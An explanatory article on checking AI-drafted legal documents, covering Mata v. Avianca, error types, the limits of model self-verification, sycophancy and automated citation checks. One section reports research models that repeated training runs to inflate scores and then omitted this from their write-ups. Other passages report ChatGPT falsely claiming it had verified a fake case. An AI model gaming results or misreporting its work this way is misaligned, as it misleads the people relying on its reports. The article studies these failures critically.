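# AI-assisted document review in which people confirm a model's claims

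## What does it mean for a person to confirm a model's output?

AI-assisted document review means checking a document drafted in whole or in part by a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text from a written request. Legal work is the usual example, partly because lawyers use these tools often and partly because judges write public orders when the checking fails. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54 percent of lawyers at private US firms reported using generative AI at work. Models hallucinate, meaning that they present false content as fact, so someone has to check a draft before it reaches a court or a client. The best-known form of hallucination is an invented court decision. A model can generate a statement that its draft is accurate, or it can list the draft's claims so that a person can look each one up.

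The first federal case on the problem began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz had little access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine." He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the filing deadline, then asked for case law, "specific holdings" and more cases, and got descriptions of decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief under penalty of perjury on March 1, 2023, after reading it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but without opening any of the cases.

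Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the decisions. The judge could not find them either and ordered copies, and LoDuca filed a set of excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, one of the cases in the brief, was real, and it answered yes. When he asked for its source, the reply, which Mondaq reproduced, began with an apology and then claimed that, "Upon double-checking," the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that the court had issued no such ruling.

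Schwartz's affidavit of May 2023 strongly suggested that before one of the filings he had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real and had believed the answer. In June he declared that he had asked only after the judge raised the possibility of sanctions, that he already suspected the case was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Because the accounts conflict, it remains unclear how much ChatGPT's assurance influenced the filings. But Schwartz had also searched for the full text of Varghese himself, and he could have learned more from failing to find it than from anything ChatGPT generated.

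A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. It doesn't check a court's records unless someone has connected it to a database and it runs a search. An invented citation reads as smoothly as a genuine one because both have the same form: party names, volume, reporter, page, court and year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual objective in the first stage of training leads to errors even when the training text contains none. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage should hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. The page number of an obscure decision is probably closer to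 a birthday than to a spelling rule. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know," so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

A claim is a statement in a draft that can be true or false and that someone can check separately. Its source is the document that settles whether it is true, such as a court opinion, statute, contract or case record. To confirm a claim, a named person compares it with its source and records a decision. A person who certifies a document vouches to others that it is accurate and answers for it if it is not, as American lawyers do when they sign a filing in federal court. Self-certification is a model's statement that its own output is accurate or that it has verified that output, such as ChatGPT's reply about Varghese.

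A person can certify a brief without confirming anything in it, as LoDuca did. A paralegal might also confirm every citation in a brief without being the one who certifies it. People can also be wrong about having confirmed. In An v. Archblock, a Delaware case that the law firm Morris James (2025) summarized, a man representing himself insisted that he had confirmed all his citations, but some of them led to no real decision. Recording the result of each check also matters. After Schwartz searched for Varghese and failed to find it, he could still suppose that the case was unpublished or hard to access. If he had needed to write "found" or "not found" beside the name, the only honest entry would have been "not found".

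### One sentence, three workflows

Take an invented motion for a tenant whose landlord wants to end the lease over an unauthorized sublease. The model has drafted this:

> The landlord cashed the March rent check eleven days after learning of the sublease, and a landlord who takes rent knowing of a breach "surrenders the right to terminate for that breach," Harlow v. Pike Street Realty (2014).

The case is invented too, but suppose for the example that it exists and that the quoted words appear nowhere in it.

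If the tenant's lawyer reads the draft and signs it unchanged, she knows that the sentence is grammatical, helps her client and sounds like the law she remembers. But she has certified a quotation without knowing whether any court wrote it, as LoDuca did in March 2023.

Suppose the model adds "All citations verified" at the foot of the draft. From this, the lawyer learns only that the model generated those words. If the model has access to a legal database, it may have run a real search, but it could have written the same line without one. She also cannot tell what "verified" covers. If a search located Harlow, the line would be partly true, but the false quotation would still be in the draft.

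AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a 2026 case in Louisiana in which a lawyer's clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors, believed the output was accurate, and filed it without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

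The last workflow uses a claim list, the model's list of the claims in the draft. Every claim stays unconfirmed until a person decides on it.

| Claim | Source | What the person finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord cashed the March rent check | Bank record in the case file | Cashed March 4 | Confirmed |
| It had learned of the sublease eleven days earlier | Landlord's email in the case file | Email of February 21 | Confirmed |
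| Harlow is a 2014 decision | Court database | Decision located | Confirmed |
| The quoted words are in Harlow | The opinion | Words absent | Rejected |
| Harlow holds that a landlord who knowingly takes rent after a breach cannot terminate for it | The opinion | Holding matches | Confirmed |
| Harlow is still good law | A citator, a database that shows whether later decisions have overruled or limited a case | No adverse decision | Confirmed |

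One sentence contains six claims. The last, that the cited case still stands, is implied by the citation. After the review, the signer knows who checked each claim, which document they looked at, and what they decided. She can replace the quotation with a paraphrase because someone has separately confirmed what Harlow holds. If a colleague checked a claim, her knowledge of it is secondhand. She also cannot tell from the list of claims alone whether the model left one out, or whether the draft omits something the motion needed.

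### Six kinds of error

There is no agreed classification of the errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) observes that courts tend to recognize fake cases, fake quotations, and a trickier group of misstatements about real cases. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* lists four kinds of hallucination. A division into six is more useful for a checker, because each kind requires a different check against a different document.

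The most obvious error is a citation to a case that does not exist. A person can catch this error by looking up the citation. Six of the decisions that Mata's lawyers submitted did not exist, and the volume and page they gave for one of them, Varghese, lead to J.D. v. Azar, which a different court decided.

A cited authority can also be real but not contain the quotation attributed to it. El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng is a real Supreme Court decision, but the fake Varghese opinion attributed a passage to it, on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, that the Court never wrote. A reviewer can settle whether a quotation is real by searching the cited opinion.

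It takes longer to find out that a real authority does not support the proposition it is cited for. The fake Varghese opinion also cited In re Rimstat on bankruptcy stays, but Rimstat concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct. Most mismatches are less obvious. Advocate Magazine points out that a citator search will find a case of this sort, and a quick skim may show that it deals with a related area of law, so the lawyer has to read it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which opposing counsel reported fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyer who had signed the brief, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

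Even a careful reading of an opinion will not reveal that a later court has overruled it, so a reviewer needs to check a citator too. Rodriguez lists citations to overruled cases among the hallmarks of hallucination that federal judges have started to recognize. Lawyers also make this kind of error without AI. Castel mentions a 1993 ruling that admonished an attorney for relying on a single decision and failing to disclose that an appeals court had vacated it.

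A model can also state facts that are not in the record. A person has to check these against the case file, because a search of published law won't settle them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of rulings from around the world, has a category for misrepresented exhibits and submissions. One early entry, a Maine case from June 2023, includes an error of that type and two fabricated decisions.

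The remaining error, which has no row in the table above, is leaving out something necessary. Suppose the tenant's lease contains a clause under which the landlord waives nothing by accepting rent. If the motion never addresses that clause, it would mislead even though every claim in it could be correct. The April affidavit in Mata similarly left out that Schwartz had looked for Varghese without success and that the excerpts came from ChatGPT. A model that builds a claim list from a draft can list only what the draft asserts. To catch an omission, a person has to start with the lease, the record and the law that favors the other side, and ask what the motion should have addressed.

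Invented cases get most of the attention, but even in Mata they account for only ten of the eighteen errors Charlotin logs. The other eight, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions, concern law that exists. The share of such errors may be growing. As late as February 2026, a federal appeals court wrote that the problem of hallucinated citations "shows no sign of abating" (Fifth Circuit, 2026). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives later figures from the same database: 2,334 cases by November, with the quarterly count down from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter. The researcher largely credits better models and tools for the decline. I expect this is at least partly right, but the database includes a case only once a court has addressed the problem, and courts notice a missing case much more easily than a subtly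 wrong account of a real one. The count could therefore fall while the less visible errors held steady or grew.

### The Fact Check List

The idea of making a model list its claims is nearly as old as public use of chatbots. In February 2023, just before LoDuca signed his brief, *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) described sixteen reusable forms of instruction for a language model. In one of them, the Fact Check List, the user tells the model to list, at a fixed place, the facts in its output that would undermine the output if they were wrong. The sample prompt covers only cybersecurity facts "that the answer depends on", on the theory that a software developer may know least about that subject and have most to lose from mistakes in it.

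White and colleagues preferred to put the fact list at the end, so that the user reads and understands the text first and perhaps notices other facts worth checking before seeing the model's selection. They left the checking entirely to the user. The same catalog includes a related pattern, Reflection, in which the model explains the reasoning and assumptions behind its answer. Unlike a fact list, which gives the user things to look up, this explanation is more of the model's text to assess.

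A list of unchecked facts is only as accurate as the draft it came from, so a later survey, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), overstates the case when it says patterns like this one can "ensure the accuracy of generated content." White and colleagues warned that the list may contain errors, and they found that ChatGPT would refuse to make one for a sample of code. Their description of the pattern includes no measurement of how often the model leaves out an important fact.

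They said users can catch omissions by comparing the list with the output, and often know enough to judge whether the list is complete. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to use the pattern when the user is not an expert in the subject. Schwartz, who had always practiced in state court, was working on a federal bankruptcy question that his own lawyers called completely unfamiliar to him. If the list had included Varghese, he could have looked the case up, but he would have had difficulty noticing a legal point that the list lacked.

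## Why is a model's word that its own work is accurate not enough?

Looking up every claim in a brief can take a person hours, while a lawyer can paste the finished brief back into the chat, ask the model whether each citation is real, and get an answer in under a minute. That answer provides some information, and it can be quite good for certain kinds of error. But it is least reliable on obscure facts and on documents the model can't access, and a legal draft relies heavily on both, so there is still reason to pay someone to open the opinions.

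### Rechecking without new information

A model without a search tool rechecks a citation using the same learned parameters that produced it. If it learned nothing about the case in training, it has nothing to check the citation against. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, which amounted to asking it to check itself. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

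They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK." In ten trials, it answered either two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. R1 could work out the count because the word was in the question, but writing out steps would not have supplied the birthday.

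"Why Language Models Hallucinate" mathematically relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in checking. The paper turns a model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability, then measures the classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and plausible false ones. After the first stage of training, the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of the mix, the model's writing is wrong at least about 20 percent of the time. Self-checks can therefore help, since a model may well be better at judging statements than at writing them. But the classifier also does badly on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays.

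In an early experiment on self-correction, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their own answers without outside feedback. On a sample of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of review and to 89 percent after two, because its revisions introduced more errors than they fixed. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and a lawyer checking a brief doesn't have the correct answers in advance.

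*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that self-correction could work if the experimenter turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words and used a neutral prompt. Huang and colleagues had told the model to find problems with its answer, which presupposes that there are some. The wording of the prompt therefore explains at least part of the disagreement.

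Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose work it takes the text to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own output or in a user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5 percent, meaning that the models often left an error alone in their own text when they could correct the same error in someone else's. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could evidently make the correction but needed something to trigger it. A lawyer who wants a self-check would probably do better to paste the draft into a new conversation as someone else's work than to ask "are you sure?" in the original conversation.

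Training can also make a model better at correcting its own work. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to teach a Gemini model to revise its answers to math problems. Before this training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points; afterward, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Reasoning models now do much of this rechecking before they show an answer. However, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that an error in the first step of reasoning had an outsized effect on the final answer in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, even though both models can backtrack.

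Most of these experiments used mathematics, where the problem contains what the model needs. Some legal checks are similar. A current reasoning model is probably good at recounting the days to a filing deadline, noticing that a party's name changes spelling on page nine, and seeing that the argument contradicts the statement of facts. But it can't tell from the draft whether page 412 of an old volume of law reports contains a certain sentence.

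A model's answers can still give some evidence of whether a reference it produced is real. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024). They had models generate titles of articles and books, then questioned the same models about them without any outside resource. Some questions were direct, such as whether the work exists, and others were indirect, such as who wrote it. When asked about a real work in several separate sessions, the models tended to name the same authors each time, but for an invented work the names often changed.

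A lawyer could use the same method on Harlow, the invented case from the tenant's motion, by asking in three new conversations who wrote the opinion. Getting three different names would strongly suggest that something is wrong, but getting the same name each time would prove less, since a model can repeat a mistake. Matching answers also wouldn't show whether the quotation is accurate. Agrawal and colleagues found these consistency checks only partly reliable, whereas a search engine query reliably exposed the invented titles. Searching for a case therefore seems a better way to check that it exists than questioning a model three times.

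### Training that rewards a guess

A model that readily expressed uncertainty could still be useful for checking its own work, but most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score below an answer containing a hallucination.

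They proposed telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50 percent a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90 percent it costs nine. A court filing calls for something stricter. At 99 percent, one false citation would cancel out 99 good ones, which is not far from how a judge might see it.

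A model's claim that it has verified its work can also be a guess. If a model was not rewarded in training for admitting doubt about an answer, it is unlikely to admit doubt when a lawyer asks about a citation. A search tool reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an admission of uncertainty when the search finds nothing conclusive.

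Some newer tests do penalize guessing. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares models, introduced AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions and takes away a point for each wrong answer. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm's page for the current version, lists law as one of six subject areas. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

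Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

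It would be easy to conclude that more than half of what GPT-6.2 Astra generates is false, but the rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. If Astra got 70 of 100 questions right, to take a round number, it would have given wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30. For three models, the published scores are enough to work out roughly what happened per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong |
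|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong answers than Argon. A lawyer who plans to look everything up might prefer Fable, since it finds more. For a self-check, Argon's habit of saying "I don't know" is more useful because that response, unlike a wrong answer, shows the lawyer which citation to look up first.

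A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 percent, lower than nearly all the leading models. The rate can also change with the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high. The questions test recall, so they don't show how these models would do with a legal database attached.

Developers publish their own hallucination rates, which can look completely different from those measured by others. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that the stated rate changed on launch day from 4.2 percent in the afternoon to 2 percent by 5:20 p.m. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis measured 50 percent for the same model. OpenAI's rate and Artificial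 Analysis's almost certainly measure different things, and neither is the chance that a given citation is false.

A stated level of confidence could be more useful than a bare "verified" if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the statements it gives 80 percent confidence are true. Kalai and Vempala noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the later stages of training reduce hallucination but make calibration worse. This seems to be fixable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models state a numerical confidence with each answer and rewarded them both for being right and for stating a confidence that matched the result. Calibration improved substantially with no loss of accuracy, while ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse.

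The evidence specific to law is older and less encouraging. In *Large Legal Fictions*, published in 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked models specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58 percent of them and Llama 2 on 88 percent, and the models could not reliably predict when they were doing so. Current models would surely do much better on the same questions. But even if a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 20 citations 95 percent confidence, one of them will be false on average, and the confidence scores won't show the lawyer which.

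### Agreement with the person who asks

Lawyers who ask a model whether a citation is real usually hope to hear yes, and models tend to give people the answer they seem to want. Researchers call this sycophancy. It comes at least partly from training on human ratings. People compare pairs of responses, the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, and people somewhat prefer responses that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, examined such ratings and found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views.

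In one test, a user responded to a model's answer to a factual question by expressing doubt and asking whether it was sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. If a model retracts correct answers this readily, neither its retraction when a user is doubtful nor its agreement when a user is hopeful is much evidence of whether its work is accurate.

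Later models were less extreme. For *SycEval*, published in 2025, Fanous and colleagues asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini math and medical questions, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers to match the objection in 58 percent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15 percent of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Objections that included a citation were the most likely to cause this harmful kind of change. That should worry lawyers in particular, because a draft that cites an invented authority looks a lot like an objection with a citation.

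Developers know about the problem and have sometimes made it worse by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. All the models in these studies are now old. Newer ones may be much more willing to disagree, but human ratings still put pressure on models to agree.

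A model's answer about its own citations depends on how the question is worded. "These are all real, correct?" makes the model more likely to say yes for every citation, whether or not it is real, while "Which of these did you make up?" makes it more likely to flag any citation, including real ones. Neither question gives the model new information about the cases. An open request, such as asking what each case decided and how confident the model is, avoids some of this pressure, but the lawyer is still reading the model's text rather than the court's opinion.

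### Documents outside the model's reach

A model cannot have learned the contents of a client's file, because the file was never in its training text. The same is true of a docket entry (an item in a court's log of a case) made last week, or a decision handed down after training ended. In the tenant's motion, the draft states that the landlord cashed the March rent check eleven days after learning of the sublease. Suppose the lawyer typed the dates into the prompt from memory and got one wrong. If asked to check the sentence, the model can compare it only with the prompt, and the two will match. It may then generate "confirmed" even though the draft repeats the lawyer's mistake.

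Overruled cases raise the same problem. If a higher court overruled Harlow last month, a model trained before then learned only from material in which Harlow was still good law. Its answer could be wrong even if it was confident and that confidence was well calibrated on everything the model learned.

A model that has the bank record, or a connection to a citator, can compare a claim with its source. This is a much stronger check than the model's word alone, and another program or a second model can also perform it. Designers of tests for legal AI use source documents in the same way. One benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, gives models 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Graders check everything the models produce against the documents supplied with the task, so they don't need a model's opinion of its own accuracy. Work that meets every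 other requirement but contains one material hallucination gets no credit.

### True statements in a misleading report

In the cases so far, the model lacked either a fact or a reason to admit doubt. A model can also have the relevant fact and leave it out of its report. The research group Epoch AI saw this happen when it tested whether models could do machine learning research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen.

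Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable's didn't improve performance at all. Yet both models reported inflated results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Their working notes show that both recognized this would inflate the scores. In its notes, Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

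Fable's final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described in detail methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out what a reader most needed to know. The researchers had to check every result themselves, so the models saved much less labor than they were supposed to.

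This was one very hard task and a handful of models, so we can't use it to estimate how often reports mislead. But it shows why a reviewer can't rely on a report just because each sentence in it is accurate. "All citations verified" under the tenant's motion would mislead in the same way if the model had found Harlow in a database but never opened the opinion.

Because the models' notes contained the missing facts, a developer might train a model to disclose them. OpenAI tried this in December 2025 with a method it called confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate report listing the instructions it was under, whether it complied with each, and where it was uncertain or took shortcuts. During training, a grader scores the confession only for honesty, so hiding a shortcut might lower that score. Nothing the model admits in the confession lowers the score of the original answer.

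OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behavior, including hallucination and cheating on tasks. On average, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. That chance is measured across all responses, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. The researchers called the improvement from training modest, partly because the model often confessed honestly without it.

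For a legal team, confessions are probably the most promising form of self-report so far. A model that took a shortcut, such as citing a case after reading only a search snippet, could disclose it, and the reviewer would know to open that opinion first. But a model can confess only problems it has some internal sign of. If it can't distinguish a false holding from a true one, even an entirely honest confession won't mention the error.

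### How much a self-check changes the odds

Suppose a model rechecks a draft containing 100 citations, 5 of which are false, and passes 98 percent of the true citations and 60 percent of the false ones. These rates are invented, but they describe a self-check that has some ability to tell true citations from false ones.

The model passes 93.1 of the 95 true citations on average, and 3 of the 5 false ones. About 3.1 percent of the 96.1 passed citations are therefore false, down from 5 percent before the self-check. The odds that a passed citation is false equal the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for false citations to the pass rate for true ones, which here is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. A model that passes everything has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged however confident its wording. A leading question is useless for the same reason, because it raises both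 pass rates and pushes the ratio toward 1.

The result depends heavily on how many false citations the model passes. In the table, it always passes 98 percent of the true ones. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| False citations the self-check passes | False citations left among those passed | Share of passed citations that are false | Chance of at least one false citation in a brief with 20 passed citations |
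|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 4.6% | 61% |
| 60% | 3 | 3.1% | 47% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.1% | 19% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.3% | 5% |

Without a self-check, a brief with 20 citations would have a 64 percent chance of containing a false one. The self-check in the example lowers this to 47 percent, which is still too high for a lawyer to sign the brief. The citations it rejects are more informative than those it accepts. It flags about four in the example, and two of them are false, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the flagged citations.

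The danger is that a reviewer will check only the citations the model flags. Suppose five in every hundred citations are false, and a reviewer who opens every source rejects 90 percent of the false ones. Working without the model's help, she misses 0.5 per hundred on average. Now suppose the model checks its own citations first and flags two of the false ones, and she rejects both. Three false citations remain among those it passed. If she still opens every source, only 0.3 get through on average, so the self-check has helped. If she accepts the passed citations without checking them, all three get through, six times as many as when she worked alone.

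The self-check can do harm even if she doesn't stop checking completely. With three false citations left, she needs to catch at least 83 percent of them to match her earlier result. If her catch rate drops from 90 percent to 80 percent, the brief will be worse than if nobody had asked the model. These errors may also be harder to catch than average, since a false citation that gets past the model is likely to be plausible.

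The better the model's self-check, the more the reviewer can miss without making the brief less accurate. If the self-check passes only 20 percent of false citations, she can miss half of those and the brief will contain no more false citations than it did with her review alone. If it passes 5 percent, the brief would contain fewer even if nobody reviewed the passed citations. Some future model, or a current one on an easy kind of claim, may well be that good. But the model reports "verified" in every row of the table, so the only way to find out which row applies is to have people look up a sample of the citations it passed.

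## Which checks can be handed to software or to a second model?

Ordinary software can compare some legal claims with their sources almost entirely by itself. For others, it can do little more than find the page a person needs to read.

In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the free case database CourtListener, Hicks (2026) matches each of six kinds of error to a way of catching it. For example, a lookup tool catches fake citations, and a citator catches cases that are no longer good law. Catching a misstated case requires careful reading, and catching a weak argument requires a lawyer who knows the client.

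| Error | What settles it | What software can do | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A court database | Look up every citation and compare the names | Follow up citations with no match |
| The quotation is not in the source | The text of the opinion | Search for the words and mark any differences | Judge whether a difference matters, and read the context |
| The authority does not support the proposition | The opinion, read with the proposition in mind | Find likely passages and flag doubtful claims | Decide |
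| A later court has overruled the case | The later decision | Run a citator, which gives evidence of later treatment | Read the later decision to see which point it affects |
| The fact is not in the record | The case file | Search for dates, amounts and names | Judge what the documents show |
| Something necessary is missing | The file, the law and the other side's likely arguments | Check the draft against a list of required items | Decide what belongs on the list, and what no list would include |

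### Looking up a citation

An American case citation gives the volume and page where a case is printed. For example, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 means volume 678 of the Federal Supplement, third series, page 443, where Castel's order in Mata begins. A program can find these citations in a draft, look up each one, and compare the case name in the database with the name in the draft. It has to compare the names because an invented case can be cited to a real volume and page, as Varghese was.

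CourtListener's free Citation Lookup page looks up only the first citation in the text pasted into it, so a careless user who pastes in a whole paragraph could assume from one good result that the other citations are good too. A separate service for developers checks every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations. Neither would help much with Harlow, the invented case in the tenant's motion, because the draft gives only a name and a year. A person would have to search by name.

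A database lookup can confirm that a cited case exists, but it can also fail to find a genuine one. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found 132 genuine citations in excerpts from real appellate briefs filed before 2022 for which CourtListener's lookup returned nothing. When they had models check the excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of these citations. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25 percent and confirmed many of the others by searching elsewhere.

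As models improve, a failed lookup also becomes weaker evidence that a citation is fake. Suppose a database lacks 3 percent of real cases. If 5 of the 100 citations in some drafts are fake, the lookup fails for those 5 and for about 3 real ones, so most of the failures are fakes. If a better model invents only 1 in 100, the lookup fails for that 1 and for about 3 real ones, so most of the failures are real cases. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models also tend to cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, and public databases are more likely to lack those. The software should therefore report "not found" instead of "fake," and someone should try a second database before deleting the citation.

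The same gap can distort research on hallucination. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the reference database's coverage determines the hallucination rates that researchers report for legal text.

### Matching a quotation

To check a quotation, a program needs the full text of the opinion and no language model at all. It can work in four steps:

1. Normalize both texts, so that curly quotation marks, line breaks, hyphens at the ends of lines and page numbers in the middle of sentences don't cause false mismatches.
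2. Split the quotation wherever the writer has marked a change with brackets or an ellipsis, and search the opinion for the pieces in order.
3. If the search fails, slide along the opinion and find the passage that takes the fewest word changes to turn into the quotation.
4. Show that passage beside the quotation, with every difference marked.

The last step matters because a similarity score can hide a serious error. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a court wrote that a dispute "specifically falls within those carve-outs," and the altered version read "specifically resides within those exclusions." Only two of the full quotation's ten words changed, so the versions are 80 percent identical, and a program that accepted anything above 75 percent would pass the altered one. Deleting the word "not" from a twenty-word quotation would leave it 95 percent identical and reverse its meaning.

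GPT-5 with search tools caught 95 percent of altered quotations, while weaker models caught only around half. A direct text comparison should catch all of them if the text is complete, so there's little reason to give this job to a model. Getting complete text is harder. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often exist only in commercial databases. These gaps largely explain why GPT-5 caught just 53 percent of wrong page references.

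A quotation can also match its source exactly and still mislead. The words may come from a dissent, or from a passage where the court describes an argument it goes on to reject. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Westlaw tool's claim that a court had recognized users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game Second Life. The opinion contains nearly those words, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's owner.

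### What a citator flag means

When a citator flags a case, someone has to read the later decision to find out whether a lawyer can still cite the flagged case. A lawyer who ignores flags will eventually cite a rule that is no longer good law. But Westlaw's red flag means only that a case is no longer good law on at least one of its points, which may not be the point the lawyer is citing it for, so dropping every flagged case will lose some good authority.

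The lack of a citator flag can also mislead a reviewer. When asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds, which describes Casey and had a positive citator symbol. The symbol was right for Reynolds but didn't show that the rule in the answer was no longer law. A person using a citator therefore also has to find the case the rule comes from and check it.

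Magesh and colleagues found a related problem in Westlaw's tool, which sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software was removing red-flagged citations after the model wrote the sentence. If so, the feature removed the citation a reader would have needed to discover the problem.

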